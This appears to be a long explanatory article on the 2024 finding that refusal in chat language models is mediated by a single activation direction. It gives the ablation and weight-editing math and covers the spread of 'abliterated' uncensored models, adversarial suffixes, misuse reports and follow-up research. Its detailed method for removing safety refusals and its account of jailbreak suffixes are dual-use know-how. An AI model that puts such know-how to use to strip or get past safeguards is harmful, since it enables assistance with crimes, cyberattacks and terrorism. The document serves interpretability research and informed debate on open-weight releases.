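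In April 2024, a larger team including Arditi and Obeso published *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a preview of its paper. They wrote that they had looked for a complete refusal circuit but found only a rough outline and learned little from it. They then guessed that many kinds of harmful request produce the same intermediate feature, and that this feature leads the model to refuse. If so, erasing the feature should prevent refusals and injecting it should cause them.

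Researchers already used differences between averages to find concept directions, and in 2023 Belrose and colleagues had erased concepts such as gender at every layer of a model. The paper *Representation Engineering*, from the same year, had extracted directions for harmfulness from Vicuna. One commenter alleged that the preview merely repeated that paper. Arditi apologised for not citing it but rejected the charge, because the relevant section of *Representation Engineering* made a model refuse more often, not less. A demonstration published alongside that paper did get past refusal, but only for one prompt on one model. The new result was an intervention that worked across many prompts and models and left the replies coherent.

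### Calculating the direction

The full paper appeared in June 2024 and later at the NeurIPS conference. In it, Arditi and colleagues started with 128 harmful instructions from collections such as AdvBench and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday requests. They ran each instruction through the chat model and saved the residual stream at every layer for each template token between the instruction and the reply. At those tokens, the model has read the whole request but has not yet written anything.

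For each layer $l$ and token position $i$, they averaged the activations over the harmful prompts to get $\mu_i^{(l)}$ and over the harmless prompts to get $\nu_i^{(l)}$. The difference-in-means vector is

$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

The difference-in-means vector points from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, and its length is the distance between them. Dividing the vector by its length gives the direction $\hat{r}$.

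Suppose a model's activations had only three dimensions and averaged (4, 3, 1) on harmful prompts and (1, −1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4, 0), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). The third number is zero because it is the same in both averages. Whatever else the harmful and harmless prompts have in common, such as being English instructions in the same template, cancels in the same way.

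This produces one candidate for every combination of layer and position. A model with 32 layers and five template tokens would have 160. To choose between them, the team used 32 further harmful prompts and 32 further harmless ones, and scored each candidate in three ways:

- how likely the model was to open with a typical refusing token, such as "I", on harmful prompts after the team had removed the candidate direction
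- how likely it was to do so on harmless prompts after they had added the candidate vector
- how far removing the direction changed the next-token probabilities on harmless prompts, measured by KL divergence

They kept the candidate that reduced refusal most when removed, provided that it also induced refusal when added and that the KL divergence stayed below 0.1. They also ruled out the last fifth of the layers, because a direction found close to the output might only stop the model from writing "I", and they wanted one that acts before the model's word choice is determined.

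Safety training makes refusals so uniform that they can be scored quickly by their first token. This scoring is a shortcut, as are the thresholds, and the paper describes the procedure as a set of heuristics that is probably not the best way to find the direction.

### Removing the direction while the model runs

Directional ablation subtracts from each activation its component along the chosen direction:

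$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^\top x)$$

The term in brackets is the component, a single number. For the activation (2, 4, 5) and the direction from the example, the component is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 + 0 × 5 = 4.4. Multiplying the direction by 4.4 gives (2.64, 3.52, 0), and subtracting that from the activation leaves (−0.64, 0.48, 5). The new activation's component is 0.6 × (−0.64) + 0.8 × 0.48 + 0 × 5 = 0. The subtraction doesn't change anything at right angles to the direction, including the 5.

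Arditi and colleagues removed the component along the refusal direction at every token and every layer, both after attention and after the MLP, so that no part of the model could reintroduce it for later parts to use. Arditi reported that ablation matters only within a narrow band of layers, and that the team removed the direction everywhere because it was simpler.

To test the opposite effect, they used activation addition:

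$$x' = x + r$$

Here $r$ is the difference-in-means vector at its original length. The team added it at all token positions, but only at the layer it came from. In the example, adding (3, 4, 0) to the average harmless activation (1, −1, 1) gives (4, 3, 1), the average harmful activation.

Earlier steering work had tried to suppress refusal by subtracting a vector, and the same numbers may help explain why ablation works better. The average harmful activation has a component of 4.8 along the direction, while the harmless average has −0.2. Ablation sets both to zero, which barely changes the harmless average. Subtracting (3, 4, 0) takes the harmful average to −0.2, as intended, but it also lowers the harmless average to −5.2, far from anything the later layers normally receive. Arditi's team found a similar pattern in real models, where most harmless prompts have a component close to zero along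 the refusal direction and harmful ones have a large positive component, and gave this as one reason for ablation's advantage. When the team tried plain subtraction at particular layers, it did not reliably stop refusals without making the text incoherent.

In Arditi's rough picture, some features, like sentiment, vary continuously in both directions, while refusal is closer to a switch, and pushing it past "off" has no sensible meaning. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes the related criticism that activation addition applies the same push to every activation, however much of the behaviour is already there.

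### Moving the edit into the weights

Ablation needs software that steps in at every layer for every token. Weight orthogonalization has the same effect and needs no intervention while the model runs. Each part of a transformer that writes to the residual stream does so through a matrix $W$. If $a$ is what the part has computed just before that last step, it adds $Wa$ to the stream. The edit replaces each such matrix with

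$$W' = W - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^\top W$$

which removes the component along $\hat{r}$ from every column. The edited part then adds

$$W'a = Wa - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^\top W a)$$

This is the original contribution after directional ablation.

For example, suppose $W$ has columns (5, 0, 1) and (0, 5, 2), and $a$ is (1, 1), so the part writes the sum of the columns, (5, 5, 3). The component of that sum along (0.6, 0.8, 0) is 7, and ablation turns the sum into (0.8, −0.6, 3). Editing the columns first gives the same result. Their components are 3 and 4, so they become (3.2, −2.4, 1) and (−2.4, 1.8, 2), which add up to (0.8, −0.6, 3).

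The same holds for the whole model because the residual stream is the sum of the token's embedding, which is its vector before the first layer, and everything that attention and the MLPs add. If none of these contributions has a component along $\hat{r}$, their sum has none either. The first layer of the edited model therefore receives the same input as under ablation and computes the same result, and so does each later layer. The two methods match only if the edit covers every matrix that writes to the stream (the embeddings, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs) and any constant terms.

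Arditi called this weight edit "just a nice trick" and a small step from ablation. The step is small mathematically, but it makes a large practical difference because the result is an ordinary set of weights that runs on ordinary software. A person can edit a model once and share it with others, who can use it without understanding its internals. Community developers soon took up the technique under the name abliteration.

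### What happened to 13 models

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, Google's Gemma, and the Chinese families Qwen and Yi. They gave the models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, which covers ten categories, including disinformation and malware. The unmodified models refused nearly all of the requests. Ablating the refusal direction sharply reduced refusals in every model and made unsafe replies common.

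Adding the vector had the opposite effect on 100 harmless requests from Alpaca. The models began to refuse and gave reasons. In one example from the April preview, Gemma declined to list five books on machine learning, saying that doing so would be unethical and potentially harmful. In another, it refused to explain why gamification is useful in education, saying that games can be addictive.

Removing the direction shows that refusal depends on it, and adding it shows that it is enough to cause refusal. The two tests are stronger evidence together, because many kinds of damage could stop a model refusing, but few would also give a vector that makes a working model refuse to recommend books. The results don't show that the direction is unique, since the team chose one candidate per model and did not test whether others at right angles to it would have passed too. Researchers took up that question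 in 2025, and several concluded that refusal involves more than one direction.

The team ran the edited models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning to check whether removing refusals had damaged their other abilities. Llama 3 70B's scores changed by less than half a percentage point on general knowledge questions (MMLU), grade-school science (ARC) and arithmetic word problems (GSM8K). Its score fell by about two points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions.

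All the edited models did worse on TruthfulQA. "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" points out that the benchmark's questions touch on conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, subjects on which a chat model often hedges or declines. The scores probably fell because the edit made the models less cautious, not because they lost knowledge. If so, the edit also affects some answers to harmless questions. Later work with automated tools and newer models has measured such side effects in more detail.

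### Llama 2 and its system prompt

Success rates on Llama 2 depended heavily on whether the system prompt was included. Arditi and colleagues ran orthogonalized models on 159 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark with its own judge model, with and without the default system prompt. Meta's long default prompt for Llama 2 tells the model to be safe and to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent.

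| Edited model | With default system prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4 | 62.9 |

The edited 70-billion-parameter model complied with 7 of the 159 requests with the system prompt and 100 without it. When the system prompt was present, adversarial suffixes optimised separately for each request worked better on Llama 2 than the edit did. The edited Qwen models did not depend on the system prompt to the same extent, but their default prompt is a short line about being a helpful assistant and does not mention safety.

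The most likely explanation is that the edit removes the refusals Llama 2 learned in training but leaves its ability to follow instructions, including a written instruction not to help with crimes. Earlier research also suggests this. The preview cites a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, which found that system prompts shift activations along a different direction from the one that separates harmful from harmless requests. If so, a model can decline a request through a mechanism that the edit does not affect, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the claim that one direction mediates refusal.

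Anyone who has the model's weights can delete the system prompt, so the right-hand column is the better guide to what such a user can do. The left-hand column matters for a business that builds a service on an edited model and writes the system prompt itself, since it suggests that plain instructions can restore some of the lost refusals.

### What an adversarial suffix does to the direction

Researchers also used the refusal direction to study how adversarial suffixes work inside a model. Arditi and colleagues tested one such suffix on Qwen 1.8B, the smallest model in their set, using 128 harmful instructions that the model normally refused. They compared it with random suffixes of the same length.

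They first measured how closely the activation at the last token before the reply aligned with the refusal direction. The alignment was strong with the instruction alone or with a random suffix, but fell to nearly the level of a harmless request with the adversarial suffix.

To find the source of the drop, they examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction at that last token. These heads attended mainly to the harmful instruction when the suffix was random. Their attention shifted to the suffix when it was adversarial, and they contributed much less to the refusal direction.

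The transformer processes tokens from left to right, so a suffix cannot change the activations of the instruction before it. Arditi noted that the refusal direction remains strongly present on the harmful instruction's tokens but does not reach the template tokens where the reply begins. A monitor that checked the whole prompt for the direction could therefore catch the request even when the suffix worked.

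The earlier result came from one suffix on one small model, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) tested more than a thousand suffixes on Gemma 2 2B in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. When they blocked attention from the suffix to the template tokens, nearly every successful attack failed. When they copied the attention outputs at those tokens from a successful attack into a failed one, most of the failed attacks succeeded. They also weakened the strongest 1% of the attention links from the user's text to the template tokens, which cut the success rate on a set of attack prompts from about 60% to 9% for Gemma, 16% for a small Qwen model and 24% for Llama 3.1 8B.

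Ben-Tov and colleagues measured attention, not the refusal direction, so their results are better evidence of where a suffix acts than of what it suppresses. They also found that blocking the same attention usually defeated the attack even when the reply was prefilled with an agreement, so a suffix must do more than get the model to say "Sure".

### What the direction stands for

The "refusal direction" is named for its effect on the model's behavior. According to the preview, the directions might represent harm, danger or something with no human interpretation. The team's method can't settle this, because every harmful prompt in the training set was one that chat models usually refuse, and every harmless prompt was one they usually answer. The difference between the average activations for the two groups therefore mixes information about the request with information about the model's upcoming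 response.

The suffix experiments help to separate recognizing harm from refusing. *Representation Engineering* had found that its harmfulness directions still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones about 90% of the time after suffixes had made Vicuna comply. Activation along the refusal direction, measured at the end of the prompt, nearly vanished when a suffix worked. These results fit a model that still recognizes harm but no longer refuses because of it. In 2025, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reported a harmfulness direction, separate from the refusal direction, at the last token of the instruction, and *HARC* (2026) found that the two diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

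The direction's origin is also uncertain. In 2024 Arditi said, based on preliminary evidence, that base models already learn some feature for harmful content and that safety training connects it to refusal. This agrees with Panickssery's finding that vectors from the Llama 2 base model could steer the chat model. Arditi's account would also explain why 128 prompts of each kind, and apparently fewer, are enough to find the direction. Safety training would only have to link a well-developed feature to a few stock phrases, and removing a single direction would break that link.

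Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof that each model they examined has at least one direction with these effects. They do not claim that the same will hold for larger models, proprietary models or models trained in other ways. They also do not explain how a model computes the direction from a request, or how it uses the direction to produce a refusal.

### Did publishing the method add risk?

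Editing a 70-billion-parameter model this way cost less than $5 in computing time. Arditi and colleagues accept that this slightly lowers the bar for anyone who wants an open-weight model without refusals, but they do not think it substantially changes the risk of releasing open-weight models, since people already knew how to remove refusals with inexpensive fine-tuning. According to the preview, the developers of every model in the study had also published a base version that never had safety training.

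The comparison with fine-tuning is the stronger half of the argument. Anyone who could calculate a refusal direction and edit the weight matrices could almost certainly have fine-tuned the model instead. The new method saved a determined attacker some money and the trouble of collecting harmful answers.

Base models are poor at following instructions or holding a conversation. The edited chat models kept those abilities, and their scores on most tests hardly changed, so they are more useful than base models to someone who wants competent help with something harmful.

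The argument is also limited to one attacker at a time. An edit that needs no harmful data or training run is easier to automate and repeat for each new release, and one person can make it and share the result with everyone else. The risk then depends on how many people download the edited models as well as how many could have made them. The argument looks too optimistic on that measure, since hobbyists later published edited versions of many open-weight models.

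The consequences of removing a model's refusals depend on what the model can do. They were limited for the models of early 2024, which had limited ability to help with serious crimes. The researchers hoped their result would inform decisions about whether to release more powerful models openly. A developer who takes the result seriously has to judge a release by what the model could do without its refusals.

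## 2023 to 2026: uncensored Llama models in public circulation

For about a year before Arditi and colleagues published their method, hobbyists had been sharing Llama models fine-tuned not to refuse requests. Their method, which edits a model's weights without training, spread quickly under the name abliteration. By 2026 Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, listed thousands of models edited this way, and more and more of them were based on Chinese models instead of Llama.

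### Fine-tuning before abliteration

Meta's first Llama models, released in early 2023, were base models, so they seldom refused anything but were poor at conversation. Community developers turned them into chatbots by fine-tuning them on example conversations, many of them written by ChatGPT. These examples included ChatGPT's refusals, so Llama models trained on them learned to refuse too.

Some developers responded by deleting the refusals from the data. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, found eight scripts that did this by dropping conversations that contained stock phrases such as "As an AI language model, I cannot". They collected 227 such phrases from the scripts. A base model, which has no safety training to remove, could then be fine-tuned on the remaining conversations and learn to answer questions without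 ever seeing a typical refusal. WizardLM-7B-Uncensored, a Llama fine-tune from 2023, is a well-known example.

Llama 2 was a harder case, since Meta released chat versions that it had already trained to refuse. Later in 2023, researchers reversed that training in experiments known as BadLlama. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the result is

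$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $r$ is small. A matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns holds about 67 million numbers. If $r$ is 8, $B$ and $A$ together hold 131,072, or 0.2% as many, so training needs far less memory and time.

Sokhansanj (2025) reports in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* that removing most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model with LoRA cost under $200. The job needed a single graphics card and cut the refusal rate to about 1%, according to *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article on experiments by Tech Against Terrorism. Another team used 100 hand-picked examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card to get Llama 2 to comply with nearly every unsafe prompt it had previously rejected.

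Money was therefore not much of an obstacle even in 2023, but a person still needed a suitable set of examples and some experience of training models. The weight edit removed the need for harmful answers and for training, and it cost under $5 for a model of the same size.

### FailSpy, Labonne and a new word

In spring 2024, soon after the preview of the refusal-direction paper appeared, a developer known as FailSpy began publishing edited Llama 3 models. FailSpy called them "abliterated", a blend of "ablated" and "obliterated" that distinguished them from the older uncensored fine-tunes. People now use the word for almost any weight edit that removes refusals.

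Many readers learned about abliteration from Labonne's *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*, a tutorial published on Hugging Face in June 2024. Labonne called Llama 3's chat models "heavily censored". He accepted that refusals help prevent misuse, but objected that they make a model less flexible. The tutorial's code was a simplified version of FailSpy's, which was based on code that the original researchers had released.

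Labonne edited Daredevil-8B, a merge of Llama 3 models. Merging combines the weights of several related models, for example by averaging them. Daredevil-8B had the highest score among models of its size on a public leaderboard for general knowledge. The edit stopped the refusals but lowered the model's scores on every benchmark Labonne ran.

Arditi and colleagues had found almost no loss on most tests of Llama 3 70B. Labonne's model was much smaller and was already a merge, and either difference could have made it easier to damage. The choice of direction may also have mattered. Labonne picked one by reading the replies to four harmful requests, while Arditi's team had discarded any direction whose removal changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts too much. One model isn't enough to tell which of these differences was responsible.

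To repair the damage, Labonne trained the edited model with DPO, the preference method Meta had used to teach Llama 3 to refuse. He avoided supervised fine-tuning because it tends to harm Llama 3 8B. The DPO run used a public dataset of about 40,000 preference pairs and lasted just under seven hours on six graphics cards. It recovered most of the lost performance, except on arithmetic word problems, where Labonne suspected that the dataset had too few examples. The repair required the kind of dataset and training run that abliteration is supposed to avoid.

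FailSpy also showed that the technique was not limited to refusal. Another of the edited models, MopeyMule, answered in a melancholic style.

Most people who abliterated models after this did not write their own code. Lin and colleagues identified 548 abliterated models by July 2025. The developers of 180 of these models named the script they had used, and they named only six different scripts in total.

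### Counting uncensored models

Testing every model on Hugging Face for refusals would take too long, so researchers rely mostly on what developers write about their models. Two large counts from 2025 used this information in different ways.

Sokhansanj searched the names, tags and descriptions of models on Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored", "abliterated" and "unfiltered". Removing duplicates and other kinds of AI model left 8,608 repositories, the folders in which Hugging Face stores models, from 1,303 accounts. The count covered models up to 9 September 2025, and these were about 0.4% of the more than 2 million models on Hugging Face at the time. The search terms were broad enough to include "roleplay", although a model for role-play has not necessarily had its refusals removed. The search also missed altered models whose developers described them in other words.

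Lin and colleagues tried to find models of that second kind. They collected 17,104 models and recorded which model or dataset each one came from. A model made by fine-tuning an uncensored model on harmful examples, for instance, is probably uncensored even if its description doesn't say so. The team trained a neural network to make such inferences, using 2,436 models they had already labelled, and it classified 11,598 of the models as uncensored. In tests on labelled models, it was right about 99% of the time.

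The study counts any model without adequate safeguards as uncensored, even if nobody ever altered it. Its most downloaded "uncensored" model is Mistral 7B, a base model published by the French company Mistral, and the list also includes GPT-J, a base model from before ChatGPT. The count of 11,598 therefore overestimates how many models people have changed to refuse less.

Both counts also include many copies. Developers often quantize models, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a model with 8 billion parameters from about 16 gigabytes to about 4. Lin and colleagues found that 8,647 of their models, or about three-quarters, were compressed versions of other models. In Sokhansanj's census, a single account held 1,593 repositories, or 18.5% of the total. The account appears to belong to one person, who converts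 other people's models into formats that are easier to run.

Later figures suggest that abliteration grew much faster than fine-tuning. Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). The report also cites research by NCITE, a counterterrorism centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, which found that abliterated models on the site outnumbered those altered by other methods. A year earlier, Lin and colleagues had counted three times as many trained or fine-tuned models as abliterated ones. The two findings are not strictly comparable, because Lin's team classified compressed copies of abliterated models under compression rather than abliteration, but the change is too large for that alone to explain. New tools had also made abliteration almost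 automatic by 2026.

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. ("Heretic" is one of the new tools.) Sokhansanj had found more ten months earlier, but with a broader search. It used more than a dozen terms and covered names and descriptions as well as tags, so the lower figure does not show that the number of models fell.

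### From Llama to Qwen, Gemma and GLM

About half of the uncensored models in each of the two 2025 studies had some connection to Llama. Sokhansanj attributed 4,386 of 8,608 repositories (51%) to the Llama family. Lin and colleagues could read a configuration file for 5,294 models, of which 2,820 (53%) had the Llama architecture, 1,158 had Mistral's and 553 had Qwen2's. Both figures for Llama only approximate the number of altered Meta models, because a search for "llama" in tags and configuration files can also pick up models that other developers trained from scratch using Llama's architecture, such as the Chinese Yi family.

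Llama took an early lead because Llama 2 was strong for its time and had a fairly permissive licence. Lin and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's success encouraged other companies to publish models. Community developers then altered later versions of Llama as they appeared. The uncensored models that Sokhansanj tested include edited derivatives of Llama 3.1 and of Llama 3.3 70B.

Other families were catching up by 2025. Sokhansanj compared models published before and after 1 March of that year and found that the share from Alibaba's Qwen family rose from 16.6% to 32.1%, and the share from Google's Gemma from 4.2% to 11.9%. Smaller numbers came from DeepSeek and from GLM, a family made by the Chinese company Z.ai. Sokhansanj attributes Qwen's rise to its growing popularity, ability in many languages and good documentation, and Gemma's to the range of sizes Google offers.

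Size probably made the newest Llama models less attractive to hobbyists. The most common size in the census is about 8 billion parameters, which suits a good consumer graphics card. Meta published Llama 3.1 at that size, but Llama 3.3 came only with 70 billion parameters, and the smallest Llama 4 model has 109 billion. Hobbyists who wanted a newer model for a home computer had more choice in the Qwen and Gemma families.

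By autumn 2026, much of the attention had moved to large Chinese models. The Taiwanese news report *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) describes altered versions of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek 4.1 that their developers advertised for cyberattacks. Anthropic had found that GLM-5.3 wrote a working exploit for a known browser flaw in 12% of attempts, and that a version without its safeguards complied with every harmful request in the test. The loss of refusals matters much more in a model like GLM-5.3 than in Llama 2, whose uncensored versions could supply offensive text and unreliable instructions.

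### How uncensored they are

Sokhansanj tested 20 modified and 5 unmodified models on 50 unsafe prompts, which DeepSeek R1 drafted and Sokhansanj revised. Sokhansanj avoided standard collections such as AdvBench because developers might have used them to alter the models. GPT-5 judged the replies. On a sample of 300, it agreed with Sokhansanj about whether the model had complied 99.7% of the time, compared with 68.3% when Llama 3.3 70B was the judge.

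On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Only about 3% of the modified models' replies were empty or nonsensical. Size made no clear difference to compliance, and some models with 14 billion parameters complied more often than much larger ones. The Llama derivatives were among the least compliant of the modified models. The most compliant included models whose developers had combined abliteration with fine-tuning or merging.

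The gap is large, but both averages count partial compliance as compliance and include some prompts that most people wouldn't consider dangerous. Some prompts came from Chinese content rules, such as a request for a poem praising Taiwan's sovereignty. One of the five unmodified models, a small DeepSeek model, complied with 39% of the prompts, while the other four averaged about 14%. For requests that are less debatably harmful, such as writing a phishing script, compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75%.

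Lin and colleagues tested altered models against the models they came from. They took 12 models for each of four methods and gave them 55 harmful prompts. The table shows the percentage of replies with no refusal phrase.

| Method | Altered models | Models they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 77.6 | 20.6 |
| Abliteration | 68.0 | 12.5 |
| Merging | 65.8 | 62.5 |
| Compression | 68.1 | 71.9 |

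Models that usually refused would usually answer after fine-tuning or abliteration. Merged and compressed models mostly behaved like the models they were made from. Fine-tuned models answered somewhat more often than abliterated ones, but each group had 12 models and the starting models differed, so the difference may not mean much. The test also counted any reply containing a refusal phrase as a refusal, even if the model apologised and then answered.

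Tech Against Terrorism got higher figures from a smaller sample. It asked 27 models for help with terrorist activity. Two of them, deliberately stripped of their safety training, complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. The 27 models together fully refused 57% of the time, which means many unaltered models were also far from safe.

### What download counts measure

Sokhansanj's repositories had 43.1 million downloads in total, compared with 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

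The five most popular accounts had 60.6% of the site's downloads, and the top 20 had 85.8%. (The paper's abstract gives the first figure as the share of the top 5% of providers, but that would be 65 accounts, which must have had more downloads than the top 20.) Anyone who had a copy of a model could also upload it elsewhere, and Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they studied had already spread to five other platforms.

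These numbers do not measure how many people use the models. Hugging Face counts downloads per repository, not per person, and a program that starts on a fresh rented server may download the same model every time. Hugging Face also does not publish figures for every repository, and Sokhansanj had none for 837 of them. Download counts can overstate the audience, for example when one person downloads ten models and deletes them all, or understate it, for example when a company downloads one model and serves thousands of customers with it.

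The download total also depends on which models a study counts. Lin and colleagues report about 179 million downloads, an average of 15,461 per model. Ten models account for nearly half of the total, and none of them is a Llama derivative. Seven of the ten are original releases by their developers, including Mistral 7B, which people download for many ordinary reasons.

### Who uses them, and for what

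Because the models run on private computers, evidence about how people use them comes from developers' descriptions, public applications and what users admit to online. It suggests that sex and fiction are much more common purposes than crime. Lin and colleagues grouped the 11,598 models in their study by the uses given in the descriptions, and a model could belong to several groups. They counted 3,446 models for erotic or other adult role-play, 2,369 for adult storytelling and 413 for offensive cybersecurity.

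The team found a similar pattern in 52 commercial websites that ran on uncensored models. Thirty-seven offered role-play, and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. The most common model, a merge of Llama 2 13B derivatives, ran on 18 of the sites. One role-play service with more than 14,000 active users offered a renamed Llama 3 fine-tune. Reporters had linked the service to prompts about child sexual abuse. By contrast, most of the 229 GitHub projects that used uncensored models were ordinary tools such as document readers and voice assistants.

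Criminals use these models, although it is hard to tell how often. A search of three underground forums found 32 listings about uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications, and in the others experienced users explained how to build a substitute for paid criminal chatbots. Michigan Public reports that a user of another forum who wanted help with scam calls got a recommendation for Heretic, and that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research a bomb attack. Nobody seems to have established whether the person in the chat room got accurate information, or anything a web search would not have found.

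*Guardrails Under Test* argues that an abliterated model would suit terrorists well because it is cheap, simple and private, and no company can notice what they are doing or close their account. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at NCITE, is more worried about encouragement than about information. In demonstrations, he saw edited models respond to a bomb plot with cheerful praise, which he thinks could push an isolated person further. Both arguments are plausible, but they are based on what the models can do rather than on recorded use. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help, but that total covers all AI tools, not only uncensored models.

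Security specialists have reason to want a model that doesn't refuse, because they write attack code to test their clients' defences and a hosted chatbot may not be able to distinguish them from criminals. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company's staff found that the safeguards on American hosted models got in the way of their investigation, so they analysed more than 17,000 log entries with GLM 5.2 on their own machines, The Stack reported. The incident is a good argument for having an open-weight model at hand, but a weaker one for abliteration, because nothing in that account suggests that the staff had edited the model. Police forces may also use altered models to simulate terrorist plots, according to Hunter.

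Other users object to refusals on principle. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, told Michigan Public that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable, and that this creates a "stifling intellectual climate". He compares a model to a search engine and sees criminal use as a consequence of its being a tool. He also says in 何's report that most demand comes from legitimate research, though the descriptions Lin and colleagues collected point mainly to role-play and fiction. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks, because nobody can control a model after its release. Arditi, whose research made the edit possible, would like people to be able to customise models without removing nearly all their safeguards.

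The models can also harm the people who download them. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million of Hugging Face's public model repositories and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. All five claimed to be uncensored, as ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) points out. In two of them, the attacker had hidden a program for taking over Windows computers. A change to the chat template on 26 November then, in effect, prefilled every reply with a command that would unpack and run the program. The choice of label suggests that the attackers saw people looking for uncensored models as good targets, though five models out of millions is very few and a download does not necessarily mean an infection.

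### Selling access to an edited model

Until recently, anyone who wanted an uncensored model for general use usually had to run it themselves. In October 2025, Sokhansanj examined 529 models on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many companies, and found one that was uncensored. The websites in Lin's study hosted such models, but mostly as part of a specific product such as a role-play character.

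Abliteration.ai, a Palo Alto company founded in 2025, sells access to an uncensored model. In September 2026 it launched a version of GLM-5.3 from which it had removed refusals by orthogonalization, the weight edit that Arditi and colleagues described. Customers can use the model in a web browser or connect their own software to it, so they don't need a powerful computer or any knowledge of the edit. The company says the edit left the model's other abilities unchanged, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. Labonne's experience with Daredevil-8B is a reason to measure those abilities before accepting the claim.

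The company's home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, lists security testers, content moderation teams, machine-learning researchers, and defence and government contractors as its intended customers. The company also offers to generate training data that other models would refuse to write. The main justification came from a co-founder, identified only as Devon, who said in an interview summarised in SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* that defenders should be able to model what attackers do and "move as fast as possible". Some security firms find such services useful for advanced testing, while others prefer to fine-tune a model themselves.

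A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the models will not produce text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. Customers can also add a filter that allows, refuses, rewrites, redacts or escalates each request according to rules they write. The filter restores a form of refusal, but it sits outside the model and is largely under the customer's control. It can help a business restrain its own staff or users, but does little about a customer who intends harm.

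Abliteration.ai could screen its customers, unlike someone who publishes a model for download, but it did not yet have robust identity checks when it launched. Its home page advertises that it keeps no customer data by default. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it alarming that American companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

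## 2025 to 2026: is refusal really one direction?

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction", the title of the 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues, could mean any of three things:

- One direction is enough to steer refusal, so that adding it makes a model refuse and removing it makes the model comply.
- One direction is all that represents refusal inside a model.
- Removing one direction always removes refusal.

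The 2024 experiments tested whether one direction can steer refusal, and later work supports the claim that it can, at least for refusals that come from safety training. Later work also gives good evidence that refusal involves more than one direction, and it includes clear cases where removing one direction fails.

### Cones of working directions

Difference-in-means cannot show whether other directions would work as well. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by gradient descent instead. They started from a random vector $r$, left the model's weights alone and adjusted $r$ to minimise

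$$\lambda_{\text{abl}} L_{\text{abl}} + \lambda_{\text{add}} L_{\text{add}} + \lambda_{\text{ret}} L_{\text{ret}}$$

The first term is small when removing $r$ makes the model answer harmful requests, and the second is small when adding $r$ makes it refuse harmless ones. The third is the KL divergence between the edited and original models on harmless requests. The $\lambda$s weight the terms.

In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, removing a learned direction stopped refusals about as well as removing the difference-in-means direction, and did less damage. Llama 3 8B scored 52.8 on TruthfulQA unedited, 51.0 with the learned direction removed and 48.7 with the difference-in-means direction removed.

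The team then looked for whole regions of working directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every mixture of a few basis directions $b_i$ in which no amount is negative:

$$r = \sum_i \lambda_i b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0$$

Two basis directions at right angles give a quarter of a plane, and three give a region like the corner of a room. The definition excludes negative amounts of any basis direction because they would push against refusal.

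Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 random directions from each cone and tested the effect of removing each one. They found working cones with up to five dimensions in every model, but as the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions had little effect. Larger models supported larger cones, perhaps because their activations have room for more directions at right angles to each other. Five is roughly where the search stopped working well, so it does not establish how many dimensions refusal has.

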